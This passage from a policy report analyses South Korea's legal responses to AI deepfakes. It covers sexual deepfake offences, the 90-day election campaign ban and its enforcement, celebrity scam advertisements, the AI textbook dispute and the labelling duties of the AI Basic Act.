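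The law allows officers to enter a chat room or talk to a suspect without revealing that they are police, or to take on a false identity. Using a false identity requires a prosecutor's request and a court's approval. In urgent cases officers can start either kind of operation before getting approval. The law limits how police may use the evidence, imposes a duty of secrecy, and provides for oversight by the National Police Commission and the Assembly. The government promulgated it on 3 December, the day Yoon declared martial law, and it took effect on 4 June 2025.

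Of all the changes, the one to undercover investigations came closest to addressing the main weakness in earlier police work. Kim's *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection* examines police decisions under Article 14-2 from 2021 to 2023. In 2023 police suspended 55 of 144 cases, or 38.2 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent for digital sex crimes in general. In 52 of the 55, the stated reason concerned the suspect, which usually means that officers could not identify or find him. Heavier penalties do not help in such cases, but undercover work can if the suspect talks to the officer or accepts payment from him.

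The last amendment of the year, promulgated on 20 December, let courts confiscate the proceeds from distributing filmed or faked images or using them for threats, and collect an equivalent sum if the money is gone. It also allowed police to request the deletion or blocking of such images when the victim is an adult. The rules took effect on 21 June 2025.

### The Network Act and the plan of 6 November

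All 281 members present on 14 November voted for a change to the Network Act, but it placed few demands on platforms. Its main sponsor, Jo In-cheol, explained in The Asia Business Daily's *Join Chul "'Deepfake Sexual Crime Eradication Act' Passed by National Assembly* that it requires the science ministry and the Korea Communications Commission (KCC), the government's media regulator, to pursue policies against the spread of deepfake videos. They can recommend that video platforms make improvements where necessary. A recommendation is much weaker than the duties to block or delete in some of the September bills.

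The government had set out stronger measures in a joint plan on 6 November. Its four parts covered punishment, platforms, support for victims and education. For platforms it proposed to:

- amend the Telecommunications Business Act so that companies could block a suspected deepfake first and ask the regulator to review it afterwards;
- require companies to remove illegal images within 24 hours of a request from the regulator;
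- order companies such as Naver and Meta to correct failures to stop the spread of filmed or faked images, and fine them;
- treat Telegram as a service that gives minors access to harmful material, because open links there lead to sexual images.

Officials also planned to use AI to find deepfakes as they appeared and automatically request their removal. They would build a website where victims could report cases, and seek agreements for foreign companies to give subscribers' details to South Korean courts and investigators. Schools would teach that making, sharing or watching such images is a serious crime. People who admitted taking part would be treated more leniently.

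The Star called this plan the first response by the whole government, but Kim counts three earlier national plans on digital sex crimes, in 2017, 2019 and 2020, which she thinks fell short. The new plan was more specific about platforms, but South Korea had little power to punish Telegram, so the plan's success there depended on the company. The punishment proposals became law fastest. Parliament had passed the main one six weeks before the plan, and the confiscation rules were in force by the following June.

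### One fake under three versions of the law

Suppose a 16-year-old boy uses an app to make a sexual deepfake from a classmate's photograph and keeps it on his phone, where a friend watches it. Two statutes matter because the classmate is a minor. One is the *Act on the Protection of Children and Juveniles against Sexual Abuse*, which protects people under 19, except those who turn 19 during the current year, so it covers almost every school pupil.

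In 2019, making or watching a sexual deepfake did not violate the Sexual Violence Punishment Act, because the maker had not filmed anyone. Article 14-2, which took effect in June 2020, made it a crime to make one, but only with intent to distribute it. Sending the file to a friend counted as distribution, but letting the friend look at it on a phone probably did not. By November 2024, making a sexual deepfake was punishable by up to seven years in prison, and watching one by up to three.

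If a court accepted that a deepfake clearly showed a minor, the child protection law imposed harsher penalties throughout. Making such material carried five years to life in prison at all three dates. In 2019, possessing it carried up to one year in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won, and watching it was not yet an offence. Since June 2020, possessing or watching it has carried at least one year in prison.

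| Date | Maker, general law | Friend, general law | Maker, child protection law | Friend, child protection law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No offence | No offence | 5 years to life | No offence |
| July 2020 | No offence without intent to distribute | No offence | 5 years to life | At least 1 year |
| November 2024 | Up to 7 years or 50 million won | Up to 3 years or 30 million won | 5 years to life | At least 1 year |

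Although the scandal was about schoolchildren, the main legal effect of the resulting law was to protect adults. If the boy had used a photograph of a 25-year-old teacher, he and his friend would have committed no offence before 16 October 2024. In 2022, Jo and Jang's *Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women's Sexual Exploitation 'Deepfake' Viewers Cannot Be Punished* described a man arrested for spreading fakes of a former girlfriend and explained that viewers could be punished only under the child protection law.

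The amendment still matters in the classmate's case because prosecutors can use Article 14-2 instead if a judge doubts that the image clearly shows a minor. They may also prefer it for a young offender, since it sets no minimum sentence for making or watching a fake.

### Overbroad offences and teenage offenders

Making a deepfake can now be a crime even if nobody else sees it, and so can watching one that somebody else made. Jeong Kyung-hwan, a legal scholar whose article the Gyeonggi foundation reviews, argues that the amended provisions create a conflict between freedom of expression and the protection of victims without settling where the limit lies. He wants the law to define more clearly how much editing makes an image an offence, whether the public must be able to recognise the victim, and how to divide responsibility when several people handle one image. Another researcher, Choi Jin-eung,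 recommended before the reform that any deepfake offence should list its exceptions.

These requests are reasonable, but parliament did not take them up. Whether an image is illegal still depends on the phrase "sexual desire or shame", despite the criticism Yang described before the scandal. In June 2026 the Ministry of Justice was still discussing changes to the Act's terms with women's organisations.

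The objection to punishing private images is weaker. Han Min-kyung studied 124 first-instance judgments, involving 129 defendants, in which courts considered Article 14-2. The verdict often depended on whether the defendant had meant to distribute the image, and judges interpreted this requirement strictly. Heo's principle that making such an image against a person's will is itself an offence gives proper weight to the woman's interest, which legislators neglected in 2020.

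South Korea's laws are still unusually severe. Texas made it a crime in 2023 to produce a sexual deepfake of an adult, with up to one year in jail. The US federal Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes publication, with up to two years in prison for fakes of adults.

South Korea's Constitutional Court also upheld broad rules on sexual material before deepfakes existed. In 2015 it voted five to four to keep penalties for material showing minors "or their likeness" (The Korea Times, 2015). The case concerned a shopkeeper who had screened a video of a woman in her twenties in school uniform. A challenge to the punishment of private viewing could be at least as close, because four judges would have struck the clauses down even though the material was on sale or on show.

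In other cases Article 14-2 is too narrow. It applies to altered recordings or photographs, so it may not cover an AI image of a recognisable woman made without any original picture. The Gyeonggi foundation also describes posts that put a woman's ordinary photograph and personal details next to a sex video of someone else. Viewers take her for the woman in the video, but the offence does not apply because nobody has combined the two images.

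The severe penalties are harder to defend because many of the suspects were teenagers. In Seoul, teenagers made up 51 of the 74 suspects police had identified by 23 September (Daum News, *Vote set for bill to toughen deepfake sex crime penalties*, 2024). Prime Minister Han Duck-soo said that many young offenders did not realize they were committing a serious crime, but that the authorities must not accept curiosity as an excuse (The Asia Business Daily, *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials*).

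Few teenage suspects are likely to receive anything near the maximum sentence. Children under 14 have no criminal liability in South Korea, and for older children a juvenile court can order probation or a stay in a juvenile institution instead of a criminal sentence. The Supreme Court sentencing commission's guidelines on digital sex crimes apply only to defendants aged 19 or over. But a criminal investigation can disrupt a pupil's education, and the new offence of viewing covers boys who opened a link from a friend. Parliament set the same penalties for viewing as for possession, though it could have set lower ones.

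The reforms also overlooked a problem for young victims. When a minor reports a crime, police rules normally require officers to keep the parents informed about the investigation. Kim writes that some girls do not report when they learn this. She wants the rule changed so that they can have an adult's help without having to drop the complaint.

### Police and platforms in private conversations

Much of the abuse takes place in closed chat rooms, so effective investigations have to reach private conversations. In 2020 critics of the platform laws had complained of private censorship. The undercover law raises the related worry that officers may join conversations among innocent people, and that suspects may tell an officer things they would not otherwise have said.

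Parliament responded by requiring court approval for false identities, limiting the use of evidence and requiring reports to outside bodies. These safeguards are weakest in urgent cases, when police can start before getting approval. Police can easily claim urgency when suspects can delete a chat room at any moment, so the protection depends heavily on how strictly courts and senior officers review the requests.

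Ryu Bu-gon, whose study the Gyeonggi foundation also summarises, proposed considering a more intrusive method, the "online search", in which investigators secretly enter a suspect's computer or phone to read what is stored there. Germany, France and Britain allow versions of this for serious crimes. Parliament did not adopt the idea, and an officer who joins a chat room sees only what its members post.

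The government's plan for automatic detection will work best on open websites, which a regulator can search with AI without reading anyone's messages. Boys who share fakes of classmates usually do so in closed chat rooms, where a company would have to scan users' messages to find the fakes. The European Union's Digital Services Act has the same limit. Its duty to act on reports of illegal content does not cover private chats on services such as Telegram and WhatsApp, because they do not count as hosting.

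### Penalties and causes

Feminist groups had asked for punishment for possession since 2020, and the September law introduced it. In 2024 they criticised parliament for going no further. *Mobilising Digital Feminism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bartolozzi, Corsaro and Van Nguyen, 2025) examines public posts from August to November 2024 on Instagram, the South Korean portal Naver and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Campaigners on these platforms blamed misogyny throughout society and asked for prevention and help for victims as well as punishment.

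Researchers have made the same argument in more detail. Kim Su-ah writes that the new rules treat deepfakes as a separate crime and overlook their connection to online harassment and gender inequality. Cho Hye-min examined 152 first-instance judgments and found that 150 involved female victims. In about 40 per cent of cases, the victim and offender knew each other, for example from school. Courts suspended the sentence in 47.2 per cent of cases, and Cho found that they gave more weight to circumstances such as a clean record than to the harm to the victim.

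One reply is that it made sense to begin with the law, because the state can change penalties in a month but needs many years to change attitudes. The support centres and the education part of the November plan also went beyond punishment. But that education consisted mostly of warnings that deepfakes are a crime, which most pupils in the Education Ministry's survey already knew.

The Gyeonggi foundation proposes teaching pupils how to act as bystanders. Schools have usually treated them as possible victims, who should protect their photographs, or as possible offenders, who should know the law. The foundation's lessons would use cases of what happens to victims after an image spreads. In one, friends and colleagues keep contacting a woman to ask whether she is the person in a video, thinking they are helping. Pupils would learn to report such images to a support centre, the police or the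 regulator, and not to share them.

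## Election deepfakes, fake celebrity advertisements and AI textbooks, 2023 to 2026

Women's groups, petitioners and frightened schoolchildren pressed for the laws on sexual deepfakes. In three other AI disputes, the pressure came from lawmakers facing an election, entertainers whose faces scammers had used in advertisements, and parents who objected to the government's AI textbook programme.

### The ban on deepfakes in election campaigns

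South Korean politicians first used deepfakes to win votes. In the presidential campaign of early 2022, the People Power Party released videos of "AI Yoon", an avatar of its candidate, Yoon Suk Yeol, that gave cheeky answers to the public's questions. Voters in their twenties and thirties liked the series, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026). The National Election Commission (NEC), which runs elections and enforces the campaign rules, did not forbid such videos. Its first guidelines, in January 2022, warned that making a deepfake of a candidate without consent, or using an avatar to spread falsehoods about an opponent, could be an offence. Asia Business Daily reported at the time on a bill that would have made it punishable by up to three years in prison to fake a candidate saying or doing something he had not, but the bill did not become law.

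In the June 2022 local elections, some of the party's candidates used the avatar to make videos in which Yoon, by then president, seemed to endorse them. The NEC could do little because election law set no penalty. This was the closest thing to a scandal before the ban, and it probably did few voters much harm.

The National Assembly's Special Committee on Political Reform took up AI-made campaign material in November 2023, five months before a general election. Members first leaned towards allowing it if it carried a label, and some pointed out that it could make campaigns cheaper. On 24 November the two main parties failed to agree, and members spoke of dropping the bill. Jang Dong-hyeok of the People Power Party then helped change the direction of the discussion by arguing that a label would not be enough, because fake videos were hard to define in law and very open to abuse. On 4 December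 a subcommittee unanimously agreed to ban deepfake campaigning in the 90 days before a vote and require labels at other times, as Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee* reported.

Jang's argument was weaker than its success suggests. A ban, like a labelling rule, has to define fake videos, and the courts still have to decide which images are "difficult to distinguish from reality". A ban does avoid the question of whether a fake is harmful.

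Members took the idea of a restricted period from California's 60-day rule and Texas's 30-day rule. The 90 days came from an existing Korean rule that stops members from publishing reports on their own work shortly before an election. The full committee approved the bill on 5 December. Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, Deepfakes Like 'AI Yoon Seok-yeol' Banned* gave the 2022 avatar as the example of what candidates could no longer use. According to Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*, the plenary passed the bill on 20 December. That was less than four weeks after the parties had been ready to give up.

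Nobody had petitioned or protested for the law. Nam In-soon, who chaired the committee, said that realistic fakes could distort voters' judgment, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns from the 29th*. Members of both parties also had a personal interest in the law, since they were about to stand for election and any of them could become the subject of a fake. The April election gave them a deadline. Few of them could expect to appear in a sexual deepfake, which may help explain why the early bills on those had moved so slowly.

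### What the election law forbids

The new Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act covers sounds, images and videos that someone has made with AI and that are hard to tell from reality. Its rules depend on the date:

- In the 90 days before a vote, nobody may make, edit, distribute, screen or post such material for election campaigning, even with a label. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won, about 7,500 to 37,000 dollars.
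- At other times, campaigners may use it if they label it as AI-generated. Those who do not label it face a fine.
- False statements remain an offence whether or not the fake has a label, and the penalty is heavier if it has none.

The ban covers deepfakes that candidates make of themselves as well as those made by their opponents. The NEC later explained that deepfakes encouraging people to vote are legal if they do not support or oppose anyone, according to International IDEA's *Korea, Republic of*.

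The law took effect on 29 January 2024. From then until 16 October, making a campaign video with a candidate's faked face carried a maximum sentence two years longer than making and sharing a sexual deepfake of a woman.

### Enforcement in three elections

The law took effect partway through the 90-day period before the general election of 10 April 2024, so the ban covered only the last 72 days. The Korea Times reported that the NEC had found 129 violations by 16 February. One video from the period seemed to show Han Dong-hoon, the interim leader of the People Power Party, comparing liberals to gangsters. Han became interim leader after the Assembly had passed the law, so the video cannot have prompted it. Experts still disagreed about how strictly to regulate deepfakes. Some experts in Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Video Use in Election Campaigns Banned* wanted strong rules because hostile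 states could use fakes for psychological warfare.

The number of fakes then rose 27-fold in a year. The figures below combine the interior ministry's count (Ahn 2026, *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election*), the NEC's deletion requests (Asia Business Daily, *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*) and the police totals (최 2026, *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*).

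| | General election, April 2024 | Presidential election, June 2025 | Local elections, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake posts found or reported for deletion | 388 | 10,510 | 10,319 (to 27 May) |
| People police investigated over deepfakes | no figure | 26 | 87 |
| People police sent to prosecutors | no figure | 3 | 26 |

The ban did not stop people from making campaign deepfakes, though nobody can know how many there would have been without it. The tools became much cheaper and better between 2024 and 2025. The 2026 total looks less alarming than the 2025 total because the local elections had thousands of candidates and the full 90 days, while the presidential campaign after Yoon's removal from office lasted only 60 days. Either the growth had slowed or the NEC's staff had reached the limit of what they could find.

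Deletion has been the main remedy. The NEC had 440 people working on false and defamatory material from December 2025, and the government moved its ministers' meeting on the 2026 elections forward by more than a month because of AI-made fake news, according to the official press release of 14 April 2026. Investigators also had a detection model from the interior ministry and the National Forensic Service that was about 92 per cent accurate in tests. That is useful for sorting posts, but at that rate the model would misjudge about 800 in every 10,000, so somebody has to check its results. Officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that they could see little of what people shared in closed group chats on KakaoTalk.

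Some posts stay up even after the National Election Commission (NEC) has asked for their removal. The NEC found 251,379 illegal election posts of all kinds across the four national votes from 2022 to 2025, and 11,105 were still online, some after nearly four years. Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* reported that Facebook, Instagram and YouTube were among the slowest to act.

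The NEC made its first criminal complaint under the ban on 29 May 2025, five days before the presidential election, against three people who ran YouTube channels. They had allegedly posted 35 images of candidates in prison uniforms and ten videos in which AI-generated newsreaders promoted or attacked candidates, according to Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*. In December 2025 a local branch of the commission fined two people in North Gyeongsang Province 5 million won each, about 3,400 dollars, according to MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025). The fines were probably for missing labels, since only a court can impose criminal penalties.

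The first conviction under the rule on false statements came on 3 December 2026. A man hoping to become mayor of a district in Ulsan had posted a fake news report in February, with an AI-made anchor, in which *TIME* magazine chose him to lead the district. He withdrew two weeks after the NEC complained to the police. The Ulsan District Court fined him 2 million won, the newspaper Segye Ilbo reported. He had posted the video before the 90-day period began, so the ban's minimum fine of 10 million won did not apply. If the fine becomes final, he will be barred from standing for election for five years, as is anyone fined 1 million won or more for an election offence.

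A more serious case concerned the campaign for governor of South Gyeongsang. In August 2026 police sought arrest warrants for three current or former public officials and the head of a design company, over deepfake videos and the suspected use of officials in the campaign. They said the four might flee or destroy evidence, according to 서울신문's *‘관권선거·딥페이크 의혹’ 경찰, 박완수 캠프 관계자 4명 구속영장 신청* (2026).

Police investigated 8,192 people over the local elections, only about 1 per cent of them over deepfakes. Bribery and other kinds of lies were much more common. Police investigated more than three times as many people over deepfakes as in 2025, but the total for all election crimes had also doubled since the 2022 local elections, and this was the first election in which police alone handled every case.

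### Objections to the ban

The law also applies to material that does not deceive anyone in a way that matters. In May 2026 someone posted an AI image of a man in a party jacket carrying his shopping through a market. The man resembled Cho Kuk, a party leader standing in a by-election. Cho's campaign said it had not made the image. Supporters often ask the NEC why it interferes with posts they made as fans, and some politicians say that no authority can police all such posts.

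Open Net (2025), a group that campaigns for free expression online, filed a constitutional complaint against Article 82-8 on 1 October 2025. Verfassungsblog (2024), a site for constitutional lawyers, had listed the Korean law among new criminal rules in Asia that work as blanket bans on deepfakes during elections, after earlier "fake news" laws in Malaysia and Singapore. The complaint about candidates in prison uniforms shows the difficulty, because some voters would see a cartoon and others a news photograph, and Article 82-8 has no exception for satire.

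The defence of the three-month ban is that a convincing fake released two days before a vote can do its damage before anyone corrects it, and that a label does not help once people have copied the video without it. That justifies a short ban on deceptive fakes of opponents, but it is a poor reason to ban a candidate's own labelled avatar for three months. Parliament had set out to allow such avatars in November 2023.

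### Entertainers against investment scams

By late 2023, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube were carrying advertisements in which famous Koreans seemed to recommend shares. The advertisements led to private chat rooms, where swindlers posing as the celebrity or an assistant persuaded people to pay money into fake trading apps. Police counted more than 1,000 cases of chat-room investment fraud from September to December 2023, with losses of about 120 billion won, or 90 million dollars. Some advertisements used deepfaked faces and voices, but many used only a photograph and a false name.

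On 22 March 2024 a group of entertainers, lecturers and financial commentators held a press conference in Seoul about scam advertisements that impersonated celebrities. The comedian Song Eun-i and the lecturer Kim Mi-kyung spoke, and 137 people signed the group's statement, including Yoo Jae-suk, one of the country's best-known television presenters. They complained that new advertisements appeared as soon as the platforms removed the old ones, and that people were losing their savings because they trusted the celebrities shown in them. They wanted the platforms to check advertisements before publishing them and the government to treat the scams as organised financial crime.

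The platforms acted first. From 28 March, Google could suspend an advertiser's account without warning for impersonating a public figure. The rule applied worldwide, and the company must have been preparing it already, because six days is too short a time to write one. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it was removing the advertisements and improving its detection. In November 2024, Google introduced a measure designed for South Korea, requiring advertisers of financial services there to prove they were authorised to sell them. This check suits the fraud better than a search for deepfakes, because an unlicensed swindler fails it whatever picture he uses.

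The state took much longer to respond. Police could already charge the scammers with fraud, but many worked from abroad, and South Korea had no general law against impersonating someone online. Platforms had no duty to check who was paying for an advertisement. On 10 December 2025, nearly 21 months after the press conference, the government announced that anyone who posts an AI-made advertisement would have to label it, and that platforms would have to make sure advertisers complied. Officials also planned to review suspect advertisements within 24 hours, block the most harmful ones before the review ended, and make those who knowingly spread false material pay up to five times the damage.

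By then the main concern had moved from shares to health. Advertisers were using invented doctors and faked celebrities to sell food supplements and medicines, often to older people. The food and drug safety ministry found more than 96,000 illegal online advertisements for such products in 2024, up from about 59,000 in 2021, though this count includes advertisements made without AI.

Parliament added the fivefold damages to the Network Act on 24 December 2025, as part of a wider law against false and manipulated information that took effect in July 2026. The labelling plan was meant to fill a separate gap in the AI Basic Act, whose labelling duty applies to companies that supply AI products and services but not to a shop or swindler who uses one to make an advertisement.

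A label will do little against fraud, because a criminal who fakes a celebrity's endorsement has no reason to add one. It may help with traceable businesses that have something to lose, such as sellers of supplements. The entertainers had asked for a stricter measure, that platforms examine advertisements before accepting payment for them. Newspapers and television reported what the entertainers said, which gave them an advantage over the victims of sexual deepfakes. Because they were famous, companies made them promises within days, but the government gave only a partial answer after almost two years.

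### Parents against AI textbooks

The Ministry of Education announced in 2023 that AI digital textbooks would enter classrooms in March 2025. The software would run on tablets, assess what each pupil knew, and choose explanations and exercises to match, while the teacher followed the class's progress. The first books would cover mathematics, English and computing for pupils in the third and fourth years of elementary school and the first years of middle and high school. Most other subjects would follow by 2028, and paper textbooks would stay in use alongside the digital ones.

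Lee Ju-ho, the education minister, in effect promised every child a tutor. South Korean families spend more than 27 trillion won a year, about 20 billion dollars, on private lessons, and children whose parents cannot pay fall behind. A teacher with 25 or 30 pupils has to aim at the middle of the class. The ministry argued that software could help the weakest pupils catch up, keep the strongest from getting bored, and give the teacher more time for discussion and personal attention.

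On 28 May 2024 a parent posted a petition on the National Assembly's site asking the Ministry of Education to postpone the AI textbook programme. It passed 50,000 signatures within the 30 days allowed and finished with about 56,000. The petitioner wrote that parents were already struggling with the effects of phones and tablets on their children, and wanted the ministry to show first that digital textbooks taught better than paper ones. No pupil had yet used the new textbooks in an ordinary class.

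Supporters and critics of the AI textbooks both had evidence, but none of it was about the textbooks themselves. Critics pointed to Sweden, whose government had decided in 2023 to pay for more printed textbooks after schools had moved heavily to screens. In the same year UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, reported that there was little robust evidence of what digital technology adds to learning. South Korea's annual survey of smartphone use put about 40 per cent of teenagers at risk of overdependence. That figure is worrying, but it comes from questions about phone use, mostly outside lessons.

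Supporters of AI textbooks could cite research showing that one-to-one teaching generally helps pupils and that adaptive practice software often helps in mathematics, but a textbook written to a national timetable might not do as well. Both sides could find support in the results of the 2022 international PISA tests. Across participating countries, pupils who used devices for learning at school for up to an hour a day scored 14 points higher in mathematics than those who used none. Pupils distracted by classmates' devices scored about 15 points lower than others. These are correlations, and they suggest that how much and in what way pupils use devices matters more than whether a school has tablets.

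The ministry went ahead with the programme and approved 76 textbooks in November 2024, though it dropped some later subjects and delayed others. On 26 December, six months after the petition qualified, the opposition majority in the Assembly passed an amendment to the Elementary and Secondary Education Act that defined textbooks as printed books and e-books and reclassified learning software as "educational material". Schools have to use approved textbooks, and the state pays for them during compulsory education. Each school can choose whether to use educational material, and funding for it is not guaranteed.

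Choi Sang-mok, the acting president after Yoon's impeachment, vetoed the amendment in January 2025, and the Assembly failed to override the veto. The ministry made a concession by letting schools choose whether to use the textbooks in the first year. About a third of schools adopted at least one AI textbook in March 2025. Almost all schools did so in Daegu, where the education office backed the programme, compared with fewer than one in ten in Sejong.

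The year of voluntary use became a poor trial of the AI textbooks. Teachers complained of difficult logins, technical faults, mistakes in the material and extra work, and many pupils seldom used their accounts. These complaints show that the ministry rushed the introduction. It is unclear whether the textbooks improved learning, because the schools had chosen to take part and a single term is too short to judge.

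Lee Jae-myung, who won the presidency in June 2025, had promised to end the books' textbook status. The Assembly passed the amendment again on 4 August, and this time Lee signed it. It took effect within days, 14 months after the parent posted the petition and in the middle of the first school year. The number of schools using the software fell by about half the following term. Publishers, which had spent heavily on books they expected every school to need, went to court.

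The parents' petition did not bring about the AI textbook law alone. The same Assembly passed much the same text in December 2024 and August 2025, and it became law only when a president was willing to sign it. Teachers' unions had also opposed the programme, and the Democratic Party had its own reasons to attack a flagship policy of Yoon's government. The parents gave the opposition an early public objection to take up, before most schools had bought anything. The law went further than the postponement they had asked for, which would have let the ministry run a proper trial, and left each school to judge the software without one.

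## The AI Basic Act and the part deepfakes played in it, 2020 to 2026

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, three weeks after President Yoon declared martial law. The vote was 260 to one, with three abstentions. On the same day, the opposition first voted to end the textbook status of AI software, a measure that divided the parties.

The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. That day an AFP report, carried by Channels TV as *South Korean Law To Regulate AI Takes Effect* (2026), described it as including "specific provisions targeting deepfakes". Yet Lee, a cybersecurity analyst writing for the Stimson Center in Washington, had concluded in *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* (2025) that the Act does not explicitly address political or sexual deepfakes. Both descriptions are partly right, because the Act makes companies label realistic fakes but does not stop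 anyone from making them.

### The first drafts, 2020 to 2024

Lee Sang-min, a Democratic Party lawmaker, proposed the first AI bill in July 2020. Its title listed research and industrial promotion before ethical responsibility, and President Moon's government had the same order of priorities. The government's 2019 National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence aimed to make South Korea the world's third most competitive digital nation by 2030.

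On 24 December 2020 the government was due to settle a roadmap for AI laws and regulation with 30 planned reforms. The roadmap's summary cited estimates that AI would add 13 to 15.7 trillion dollars to the world economy by 2030, and listed unfair algorithms, a wider gap between social groups and sudden changes in employment as risks. The Iruda chatbot went online that week, so the scandal over it cannot have prompted the roadmap.

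The chatbot Iruda was probably one of several causes of the bills that came next. The phrase "foundation for trust", now part of the Act's full name, was in the title of a bill from July 2021, six months after Iruda went offline. The European Commission had also published its draft AI Act in April 2021, and Korean lawmakers soon began to sort AI systems by risk, as the Commission had.

In February 2023 a subcommittee of the committee for science, ICT and broadcasting merged seven bills into one. According to *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023), businesses dealing with AI in "high-risk" areas would have had to tell users that a product ran on AI and take steps to make it safe and trustworthy. The areas included:

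- systems that judge or score people in ways that affect their rights;
- decisions by public agencies;
- the use of biometric data in investigations and arrests;
- energy, drinking water, health, medical devices, nuclear facilities and traffic.

The most disputed part of the draft was an article headed "permit first, regulate later". Under it, the state could not restrict the development or release of AI unless it threatened people's lives, safety or rights, or was likely to do serious harm to public order. This meant a small company could launch a product without first proving it harmless. Civic groups, including PSPD and the lawyers' association Minbyun, objected that people would have to suffer harm before the state could step in.

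The chatbot Iruda was an early example of how such a rule might work. Supporters of the clause could point out that the regulator fined the company quickly, but by then the company had trained the chatbot on people's private messages.

In July 2023 the National Human Rights Commission, a state body whose advice does not bind parliament, sided with the critics and asked the Assembly to bring the draft closer to the European one. It wanted a longer list of high-risk areas, checks before release, orders to suspend dangerous systems, assessments of the effect on human rights, and stronger remedies for the people affected.

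By then the draft was also out of date. It regulated AI according to the field in which a company used it, and a general chatbot or image generator does not belong to any one field. In June 2023 the law firm Shin & Kim reported in *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향* that ChatGPT had intensified the debate on AI ethics, trust and high-risk systems.

The full committee never voted on the merged draft. The same committee handles broadcasting, and the parties spent much of the term fighting over control of the public broadcasters. The draft lapsed with the 21st Assembly in May 2024.

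### The merger of 19 bills

Members of the new Assembly started again at once and had filed six AI bills by the end of June 2024. They eventually filed 19. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), five came from the ruling party, 12 from the opposition, and two jointly from members of both.

The committee for science, ICT and broadcasting unanimously approved a merged version of the act on 26 November, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved it on 17 December, three days after the Assembly impeached Yoon. Choi, a law professor at Gachon University, notes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that both parties overwhelmingly supported the act in the final vote despite the crisis.

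When Yoon declared martial law on television, the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, assumed that the video was AI-generated. The governor of the central bank and some of Yoon's own staff reacted in much the same way. The incident may have reminded members why labels matter, but it came a week after the committee had settled the text.

The main deepfake amendment of 2024 took 30 days from the first bill to the final vote, while the AI Basic Act took four years and five months, or about seven months counting from the start of the new Assembly. A constitutional crisis hardly delayed the Act once the parties had agreed on a text, so the earlier delays had more to do with disputes in the committee than with a lack of public demand. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025 and allowed a year to prepare for it.

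### What the Act requires of companies

The Act now has 46 articles, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). Seventeen are in the chapter on developing AI technology and the AI industry, with headings such as business start-ups, data centres and support for small companies. Only six, Articles 31 to 36, place duties on companies.

Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the regulatory part of the Act into three tracks: transparency, safety for the most advanced models, and wider duties for systems in sensitive fields. The table lists the duties.

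| Duty | Companies it applies to | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to users (Article 31) | Those offering products that use generative or high-impact AI | Tell users beforehand that the product runs on AI |
| Labels on output (Article 31) | Those offering generative AI | Mark the output as AI-generated |
| Labels on realistic fakes (Article 31) | Those whose systems produce sound, images or video that are hard to tell from reality | Tell users in a way they can clearly recognise |
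| Safety (Article 32) | Those with very large models | Identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and report to the ministry |
| High-impact AI (Articles 33 to 35) | Those offering AI in listed fields | Explain results, provide human oversight, protect users and keep records |
| Local representative (Article 36) | Large foreign companies without a Korean office | Appoint someone to deal with the authorities |

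The guidelines that Shin & Kim summarise set different labelling rules for content that stays inside a service and content that users can download or share. A chatbot can show a notice on the screen, but an image that leaves the service has to carry its own label, which can be a visible logo or an invisible mark that software can read. If the mark is invisible, the company must also tell the user at least once that the content is AI-generated.

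Realistic fakes have a stricter rule. An invisible mark is not enough, and a fake video normally has to show its label from beginning to end. For artistic or creative works, the label can appear in a way that does not spoil the viewer's enjoyment.

"High-impact" AI means systems that can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in certain fields. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten such fields, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring and loans, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add others by decree. Companies must explain the main criteria behind a result and let a person supervise the system, according to the law firm Cooley. They need only "make efforts" to assess the effect on basic rights.

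The maximum fine is 30 million won, about 20,000 dollars. Cooley lists four grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about the AI, failing to appoint a local representative, refusing an inspection, and disobeying an order from the Ministry of Science and ICT. A company that leaves the label off a deepfake would therefore probably be fined only if the ministry ordered it to add one and it refused, though several news reports said that failing to label output could itself lead to the maximum fine.

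### Why the Act does not reach a pupil who makes a deepfake

All these duties fall on "AI business operators", which either develop AI and offer it to others, as Naver and OpenAI do, or build products on AI that someone else developed. Everyone else is a user, and users have no duties. For example, Shin & Kim say a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora need not label them under this Act. A film studio that buys computer-generated scenes is also a user.

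The Sexual Violence Punishment Act and the child protection law apply to a schoolboy who turns a classmate's photograph into a sexual image. The AI Basic Act does not apply to him because he is a user, so he could remove the label from the image without violating the Act.

The Act covers any activity that affects users in South Korea, so the company or person behind the app counts as an operator even if based abroad. But the Act offers few means of reaching an anonymous operator who takes payment in cryptocurrency. A foreign company must appoint a local representative only if, in the previous year, it earned at least 1 trillion won in total or 10 billion won (about 6.6 million dollars) from AI services, or if it had an average of at least a million Korean users a day. The Telegram channel that *Hankyoreh* reported in August 2024 had some 220,000 members worldwide. At half a dollar an image,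 it would have needed to sell about 13 million images in a year to reach the 10 billion won threshold.

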